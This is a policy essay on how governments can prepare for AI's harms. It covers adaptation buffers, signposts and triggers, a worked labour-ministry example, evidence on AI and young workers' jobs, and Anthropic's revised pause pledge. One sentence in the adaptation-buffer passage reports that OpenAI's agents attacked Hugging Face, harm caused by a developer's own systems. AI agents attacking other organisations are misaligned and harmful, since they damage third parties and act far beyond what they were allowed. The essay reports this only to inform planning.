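Retraining helps only with lost jobs, but some other measures help with several kinds of harm, including some that nobody has predicted in detail. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the harm from a given AI capability once it has spread to a given extent. They see it as a complement to controlling which systems companies build and who can use them. Such control becomes harder as the number of developers grows and can block good uses along with bad ones.

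Bernardi and colleagues describe three ways society can adapt to a harmful use of AI. It can *avoid* the use, *defend* against it so that it does no damage, or *remedy* the damage afterwards. For AI-assisted attacks on hospitals, the police can deter criminals, hospitals can fix weaknesses in their software, and staff can keep backups and practise working with paper records.

| Measure | Criminals attack with AI | A shared AI system fails in every hospital |
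|---|---|---|
| Avoid: catch and punish attackers | Helps if police can identify them | No help |
| Defend: fix software weaknesses | Helps | Little help |
| Remedy: keep backups and practise on paper | Helps | Helps |

Backups and paper procedures are the most robust of these measures because their value in a breakdown depends least on what caused it. But they don't stop criminals from stealing patients' records or make stolen records private again, so a hospital that relied on them alone would be badly prepared for a leak.

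In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner of Georgetown University proposes a way to schedule such preparations. When a leading company first builds a system with a dangerous capability, few others can match it, but the capability spreads as the cost of matching it falls. Toner calls the time before it spreads an *adaptation buffer* and argues that governments should use it to prepare, because they can't keep the capability scarce forever.

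A buffer is useful only if it lasts longer than the preparations take. One way to estimate its length is to measure how far *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, lag behind the best closed ones. In November 2024 Epoch AI put that lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. In October 2025 it estimated an average of about three months on its index of general capability. Models that fit on a single consumer graphics card took longer to catch up, but still less than a year. These estimates predate the models of 2026, so anyone planning around a buffer now needs a new measurement.

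A three-month buffer would be too short for many institutions. In the earlier hospital example, criminals with AI break in 80 times a year if no hospital has the new defences and 20 times if all of them do. Suppose hospitals start work on the defences when a closed model is released and need nine months to finish. A one-year buffer would let them finish before criminals get an equivalent open model, but a three-month buffer would leave them exposed for six months, with 40 expected break-ins instead of 10. They would still finish in time if the developer warned them and gave them access to the closed model six months before its release.

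The average lag is also only a rough guide to any particular danger. Open models may catch up faster in programming than in biology, and a thief who copied a closed model would end the buffer immediately. A buffer offers no protection from the first company to have the capability. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the harm came from the developer's own systems and did not depend on the capability spreading.

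The labour ministry has as long to prepare as firms take to adopt the system and reorganise, which may be much longer than three months but varies a great deal between industries. The lag of open models is the wrong measure for the ministry because a retailer can rent a closed model on the day it goes on sale, so agents could lose their jobs before any open model catches up.

### Applying these ideas to AI policy

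Some recent work on AI policy recommends this approach. Sarma and colleagues want officials to use forecasts of advanced AI to identify scenarios to prepare for, rather than optimise policy around the forecast numbers. They point out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They also say that plans for demanding scenarios often work well in easier ones. This holds for hospital backups but not for plan C, a large programme designed for rapid displacement, which costs 35 if AI spreads slowly.

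*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) starts with what a government would need to do in a crisis, such as restore a network or warn the public. Planners would work through a broad set of AI scenarios and list the abilities each one requires. A government couldn't afford everything on the list, so the paper proposes two tests for setting priorities under deep uncertainty: whether an ability would be valuable in many futures, and whether it offers cheap protection against the worst ones. It names robust decision making as one way to apply these tests. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency already keeps a similar list for other disasters, so governments wouldn't need to invent a new kind of planning.

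Plan B passes both tests, because it costs little in mild futures and limits the loss in the worst of the original three futures. A vaccine stockpile against one engineered virus might pass only the second. A government that ranked measures only by how many futures they help in would never buy the stockpile, so it should reserve part of its budget for measures that pass only the second test.

Mengesha is more concerned with how separate organisations' plans fit together. AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm, and few set out how the companies would work with others if prevention failed. Preparing for failure is expensive and everyone benefits from it, so each company has a reason to leave it to others. Mengesha also notes that broader frameworks for societal adaptation don't specify how to put them into practice.

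Mengesha proposes a *Scenario Response Registry* as a remedy. A public authority would publish scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file what they would do, when, and with what resources. The authority would then look for gaps and conflicts. It might discover, for instance, that hospitals plan to restore their records from a cloud provider that plans to shut down its service in the same emergency. Each plan could look robust on its own, so the authority would find the conflict only by comparing them.

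A company could still file an impressive plan that it didn't intend to carry out. Mengesha suggests that companies post a bond and lose it if they don't act when the conditions in their plan occur. Companies may resist this, because vague plans leave them free to respond to competitors and to bargain with regulators. Bonds would also encourage them to promise as little as possible, so Mengesha would reward better plans with lighter regulation or access to public computing power.

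## Watching which pattern is emerging and changing course

A programme that can expand at short notice is useful only if somebody notices in time that it needs to expand. *Adaptive planning* means deciding in advance what to watch and how to respond. Planners choose *signposts*, observable indicators of the pattern that is emerging, and give each one a *trigger*, a value at which an agreed action or review starts. They also prepare the action and work out how long it will take to have an effect.

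### A map of actions

Much of this method comes from flood defence. In 2013 the Dutch researcher Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues described *dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, which treat a plan as a map of possible routes. Planners estimate the conditions under which each action would stop being adequate, and mark which other actions would still be available at that point. London's plan for the Thames estuary is similar. The Environment Agency regularly checks sea level and other indicators to decide when to raise the river walls and upgrade the Thames Barrier. After a ten-year review, it moved the date for raising the walls upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050.

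The labour ministry could draw a map of its three plans. In the four earlier scenarios, between 3,100 and 31,300 customer-service agents were out of work at a typical time. The capacities and times below are invented.

| Action | Adequate while agents out of work stay below | Next action | Time to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: keep present programmes | 5,000 | B | 24 months |
| B: build one that can expand | 20,000 | C | 12 months |
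| C: launch a large one | 40,000 | Public jobs or income support | Not known |

The ministry shouldn't wait until 5,000 agents are out of work before it starts on plan B, because plan A would then be inadequate for two years. Suppose the number rises by 150 a month and the figures arrive two months late. The trigger should then be

> 5,000 − 150 × (24 + 2) = 1,100

If the number rises by 200 a month instead, the formula gives −200. No value of this signpost would give enough warning, so the ministry needs a signpost that changes earlier or a shorter preparation time.

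### What a signal is worth

Suppose everyone at the ministry assigns a probability of 70 percent to slow absorption, 25 percent to changed tasks with rehiring, and 5 percent to rapid displacement. On the earlier cost figures, keeping the present programmes is cheapest on average, at $75 million compared with $106 million for the expandable programme.

An official suggests watching for a surge in announcements of call-centre closures. She estimates that a surge would appear early in 70 percent of cases of rapid displacement and in 20 percent of other cases. Out of 1,000 futures, 50 would end in rapid displacement. The surge would appear in 35 of those and in 190 of the other 950. If the surge appears, the probability of rapid displacement is therefore 35 / 225, or about 16 percent.

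| What the ministry has seen | Probability of rapid displacement | Cost of plan A | Cost of plan B | Cost of plan C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5% | 7.5 | 10.6 | 32.8 |
| A surge | 16% | 17.8 | 13.9 | 31.9 |
| No surge | 2% | 4.5 | 9.7 | 33.0 |

If the surge appears, plan B becomes the cheapest on average, even though rapid displacement is still unlikely. A ministry that keeps plan A and switches only if it sees the surge has an average cost of about $66 million, compared with $75 million if it never checks for the surge. The difference, about $9 million, is the most the ministry should pay to collect the data.

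A signpost is more useful the more its likelihood differs between rival interaction models. The surge is 3.5 times as likely under rapid displacement (70 percent) as otherwise (20 percent). If the second figure were 60 percent, seeing the surge would raise the probability of rapid displacement only from 5 to about 6 percent, and plan A would still be cheapest. Before collecting any data, the ministry can write down what it would expect to see in the first year or so under each pattern.

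| Signpost | Slow absorption | Changed tasks with rehiring | Rapid displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of firms using AI | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Hiring of new agents | Falls | Falls, then recovers | Falls |
| Dismissals of agents | Little change | Rise | Rise |
| Dismissed agents rehired within six months | Few to rehire | Many | Few |
| Vacancies in other occupations | Normal | Normal | Scarce |

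The share of firms using AI is probably the most quoted of these figures, but it can't help the ministry choose a plan because it rises in all three patterns. Dismissals distinguish slow absorption from the other two patterns, and rehiring distinguishes those two from each other, but only after six months. Vacancies also fall in an ordinary recession, so scarce vacancies are weaker evidence than they appear in the table.

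Several signposts together can be much stronger evidence than one. Two independent signposts, each as informative as the surge, would raise the probability of rapid displacement from 5 to 39 percent. But closure announcements and dismissals partly reflect the same events, so a ministry that treated them as independent would become too confident.

### Counting the time

The calculation above assumed that plan B works as well after the signal as before it. In practice, some agents will lose their jobs while the ministry is still hiring instructors, which raises the cost of plan B under rapid displacement above the original 40. If the delay raises it above about 65, plan A is cheaper even after the surge, because the new programme would come too late for too many people. The ministry could then no longer make good use of the signal, even though it was accurate.

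AI may also change a great deal during the preparation. Suppose the ministry needs 24 months to pass a law, agree a budget and hire instructors, and the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months. After six doublings, AI that could do one-hour tasks at the start could do 64-hour tasks by the first class, which is more than a week and a half of work for a person. Employers won't adopt it that fast, but a course designed at the start might train agents for work that AI has since learned to do. The ministry should therefore secure the money and buildings early but wait to choose the subjects. If it passes the law and signs contracts with colleges now, leaving only six months of work after the trigger, the length of task grows less than threefold in that time.

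Sarma and colleagues make a similar point about American policy. They would let labour policy wait for observed effects only if retraining capacity, benefits that workers can carry between jobs and room in the budget for unemployment insurance were already in place, because these take years to legislate. They also acknowledge that a gradual response depends on disruption taking years. If AI automated much office work quickly, retraining might fail because there would be too few new jobs to train for.

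They recommend "clear reassessment triggers" tied to things people can observe. For example, if an AI system could complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, that would be a reason to revise plans that assume slow progress. They would monitor five areas: reasoning on unfamiliar problems, the automation of AI research, economic usefulness, spending on computing, and capabilities that matter for national security. If progress is fast, they say, annual assessments will be too slow, and planners will need several imperfect indicators they can check continuously.

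But the same report warns against treating these indicators as trip wires that set off a fixed response. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, but none by itself led to a dramatic change in policy. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute what crossing them means, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw.

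The recommendation and the warning are compatible if reaching a trigger starts a review instead of a fixed response. But a minister can postpone a review or ignore its result. The ministry could make cheap first steps, such as signing up instructors, automatic and require a public decision on the expensive ones within, say, 60 days.

### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. In the earliest results, from September 2023, 3.7 percent said they did, according to Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*. The survey originally asked about AI used in producing goods or services. In late 2025 the bureau widened the question to cover any business function, and the reported share jumped from about 10 percent to about 18. Under the new wording, it then rose to 22 percent in eight months, according to the Federal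 Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026).

So roughly 8 of the 18 points of growth since 2023 probably came from the new wording. A government that had planned to act when the figure reached 15 percent would have hit that threshold when the question changed, even though firms hadn't suddenly changed what they were doing. Statisticians can reduce this problem by still asking a random half of firms the old question for a few months after a change. Comparing the two groups' answers shows how to convert one series into the other.

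### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most closely watched evidence on employment comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) track 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that stayed with ADP throughout the study. They rank occupations by exposure to AI, which is how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could help with. They then compare how employment in these occupations has changed since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

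By June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grown by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, there is no sign of mass job losses, since employment in the most exposed fifth grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent in the whole sample.

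The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring. Among young workers, departures fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. For the ministry, this looks like slow absorption, in which firms stop replacing people who leave. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the figures monthly, shows the same age pattern among customer-service representatives: clear declines for workers up to 30 and growth for older ones. A retraining programme for dismissed agents would miss most of the people affected, because employers never hired them.

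Rapid displacement could also begin with a hiring freeze, so the gap alone is weak evidence of which pattern will follow. Departures have not risen, which is modest evidence against rapid displacement. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of California that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

Monthly readings need some patience, because a small rise can be mistaken for a recovery. Employment in highly exposed occupations was 0.2 percent lower in June 2026 than a year earlier, according to Nela Richardson, ADP's chief economist. In July it was 0.1 percent higher than a year earlier, Richardson reported in *Canaries Dashboard*. The exposed occupations still fell slightly further behind, because growth in the least exposed occupations rose from 0.6 to 1.1 percent over the same month.

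### Why the studies disagree

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not measurements of AI's effect, partly because occupations also differ in education. In a separate comparison, young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations did about 18 points worse than those in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for each occupation's share of graduates, exposure to interest rates and suitability for remote work shrinks the gap to about 5 points. The 95 percent interval implied by their standard error runs from about 20 points worse to 10 points better, so the adjusted data are compatible with no effect or with the whole original gap.

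Adjusting for education may also remove some of AI's real effect. If AI is best at the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks, it will harm graduate occupations most, and comparing only occupations with similar education will hide much of that harm. The payroll data can't show whether the differences between occupations with more and less education are due to AI or to something else.

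Studies that compare firms get different results from studies that compare occupations. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied Denmark, where researchers can link AI use to official records of workers and their employers. Karger and colleagues report that Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among early-career workers, but that it was not strongly linked to whether a worker's own firm had adopted generative AI. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes an American study of spending data from more than 21,000 firms, by the finance company Ramp and the research company Revelio Labs. At the firms that invested most in AI, entry-level head count grew by 12 percent in the two years after adoption.

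These results count against the simplest explanation, in which a firm buys AI and then hires fewer juniors, but they don't rule out a wider effect on hiring. Firms that are growing anyway have more money for AI. A firm that uses AI well may also win customers from rivals, which then recruit fewer people. Or a firm may stop recruiting before it buys AI because it expects to need fewer staff soon. In the last two cases, AI would reduce hiring mainly at firms that don't use it, so comparing them with firms that do would be misleading.

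Timing raises another doubt about whether AI caused the decline. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) finds that graduates from 2022 onwards took longer to find jobs with high AI exposure, but that the deterioration began months before ChatGPT was released. Only 3.7 percent of firms were using AI in September 2023, so AI use is unlikely to have caused much of the early decline. A February 2026 update to the Stanford dashboard reports that, with the fullest controls, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024, and that non-AI factors probably drove the earlier part.

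The table sets out what each explanation predicts and how that prediction has fared.

| Explanation of the gap | What should also be true | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Higher interest rates | The gap stops growing once rates peak | It kept growing until mid-2026 |
| A slump in technology firms | The gap disappears without them | It remains |
| A weak market for all young people | Exposed and unexposed occupations suffer alike | Exposed ones did worse |
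| Something else about graduate jobs | The gap shrinks among occupations with similar education | It shrinks a lot |
| AI replacing juniors where firms use it | Adopters cut junior hiring more than others | Danish and Ramp data don't show this |
| AI doing tasks on its own | The gap is largest where people delegate whole tasks to AI | It is |

The last row is the best evidence that AI plays some part. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of conversations with Anthropic's Claude models to separate occupations in which people mostly delegate tasks to the AI from those in which they mostly work with it. Young workers' employment fell where delegation was common, and the relation weakened steadily with age. Interest rates and remote work wouldn't obviously cause that pattern. But occupations where delegation is common may differ in other ways, and Claude users are not a random sample of workers.

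A weak job market for young people is also part of the explanation. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* finds that unemployment has risen over three years for young workers with and without degrees, and concludes that AI is probably not driving the weakness. This is a good argument about youth unemployment in general, but it is less effective against the payroll results, which compare young people with other young people.

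Together, the studies make it plausible that AI has reduced junior hiring in some occupations since about 2024, but they don't establish by how much. Their findings disagree partly because one study measures how occupations have diverged, another compares firms that adopted AI with other firms, and a third examines when graduates' troubles began.

### What would separate AI from other causes

One approach is to base the measure of each person's exposure to AI on information from before AI could affect it. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) measures exposure by college major, using the occupations that each major's graduates typically entered before AI spread. A student who chose accounting in 2019 couldn't have been reacting to ChatGPT. If graduates from exposed majors fared worse only after AI use became common, and the decline was larger where AI use became more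 common, that would be stronger evidence that AI was the cause than a gap between occupations.

Random variation in adoption would be better still. The office-by-office trials described earlier could show how AI affects hiring inside a firm, and a two-stage trial across local markets could detect jobs lost at rival firms.

Everyone also needs to agree on what exposure means. *'We are driving in the fog'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a comparison of five measures that researchers use, made by Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo. Two are based on what workers do with AI assistants, and the others on expert judgements, a chatbot's ratings of its usefulness, and skills mentioned in job advertisements. The measures disagree most about telemarketers, tax preparers and writers, who are among the workers people most expect AI to replace. The payroll gap still appears under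 several different measures, which is reassuring. But a ministry should choose its measure before seeing the results, because otherwise it could find support for almost any view of one of these occupations.

### The economists' statement

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a four-sentence statement called "We Must Act Now". It warns that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in much less time. It asks economists, policymakers and technology leaders to "understand the economics of transformative AI" and to build institutions that steer AI towards complementing people. Two days later, Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported that nearly 2,000 people had signed.

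The organisers were Brynjolfsson, Korinek, Cunningham and Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto. In *We Must Act Now* (2026), the Stanford Digital Economy Lab release that accompanied the statement, Korinek argues that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution objected that policymakers would be acting before they had any idea what they were doing, and was glad nobody had tried to steer the development of the steam engine.

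Cochrane and Korinek both have a point, and whose argument matters more depends on the action. Cochrane's objection is strong against rules that would be hard to reverse and rest on one guess about AI's effects, but weak against collecting data or preparing a retraining programme that a minister can leave unused. Korinek's argument is strongest for actions that take a long time to prepare, because a government that waits for clear evidence before it starts preparing will then have to wait until the preparation is finished.

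The statement is too short to specify what to measure, but some of its signatories have been more specific elsewhere. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes plans to track work, productivity, skills and the value that AI creates. The American Economic Association has published a summary of a discussion among economists who wanted better measures of AI adoption and easier access for researchers to data on individual firms. They gave priority to keeping questions about AI in large government business surveys, because private data, though fast, cover only the provider's customers. ADP's sample, for instance, has too many large firms and too few shops and restaurants, and the gap among young workers is larger in its data than in national surveys.

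The labour ministry would benefit most from also tracking where former customer-service agents end up and how many school-leavers and graduates apply for customer-service jobs without getting one.

### How triggers fail

Many signposts change too late to give planners much warning. Unemployment among agents rises only after employers have dismissed them, and the official figures appear weeks later. Earlier signposts, such as closure announcements, are usually less reliable, so planners have to trade warning time against accuracy.

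An indicator's meaning can also change when researchers change how they calculate it. Early versions of the Canaries study emphasised an estimate that adjusted for shocks to individual firms, which gave a decline of 13 percent on data to July 2025. The latest version emphasises a simpler comparison, which gives 19 percent. Comparing the two headline figures suggests that the gap grew by 6 points in a year, but measured the same way at both dates, it grew from 15 to 19 percent. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) give the comparable figures in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. They explain that estimates adjusted for firms' overall hiring had become more sensitive to technical choices. Even with the change disclosed, a trigger tied to the old number would have needed rewriting.

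A capability test can stop being useful within months. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues listed FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, among the tests on which the best models were still well below experts. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on the corrected version of FrontierMath's hardest tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). A planner who had chosen that test would have to find another, because it can no longer measure progress.

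False alarms are unavoidable when the event is rare. In the ministry's example, 190 of the 225 surges (about five in six) are not followed by rapid displacement. Acting on every surge is still right on average, because building plan B needlessly does far less harm than lacking it in the worst case. But a minister who has built it twice for nothing may refuse to do so a third time. Publishing the expected rate of false alarms at the start helps keep the first one from discrediting the signpost.

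An indicator can be measured accurately and still give a false alarm if its relation to what it predicts has changed. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending people money automatically once the three-month average of the US unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. This rule had matched past recessions well. Unemployment crossed the threshold in July 2024, but no recession followed that year. Sahm had warned that immigration was enlarging the workforce, so unemployment could rise without the usual wave of layoffs.

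### Commitments that give way

A trigger can also be met without any effect because the people who promised to act on it have changed their minds. In 2023 Anthropic pledged to pause the training of more capable models if it could not make them adequately safe. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

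Anthropic's main reason was that if one careful developer paused, less careful ones would carry on and set the pace, which could leave the world less safe. It also argued that tests often can't clearly show whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, and that governments had been slow to introduce rules binding everyone. It replaced the pledge with a promise to publish safety goals and regular reports on risk.

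The argument about competitors is coherent, since stopping alone might achieve very little if rivals would reach the same capability a few months later with weaker safeguards. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing would require a large sacrifice. The company also wrote the pledge, judged whether it had met the conditions and had the power to amend it. Outsiders whose plans relied on a pause had no say. Anyone who forecasts AI's effects should therefore treat a voluntary commitment as a statement of present intentions, and ask what the company would have to give up to keep it when it applies.

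A company can build some of this into its commitment at the start. If it will pause only when its main rivals do, it can say so and invite them to sign the same terms. This is less impressive than an unconditional promise but more likely to be kept. The company can let an outside body decide whether the condition for pausing has been met. It can also promise smaller steps that it could take even if its rivals did not, such as delaying a release by a month.

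The labour ministry has the same weakness. Its trigger is most likely to be reached when many people are losing their jobs, which is also when tax revenue falls and the finance ministry wants to cut spending. Parliament could put the first year's money into a separate fund now, to be released when dismissals pass the trigger. A later government could still take the money back, but only by passing a law, and the dismissed agents would see it happen.
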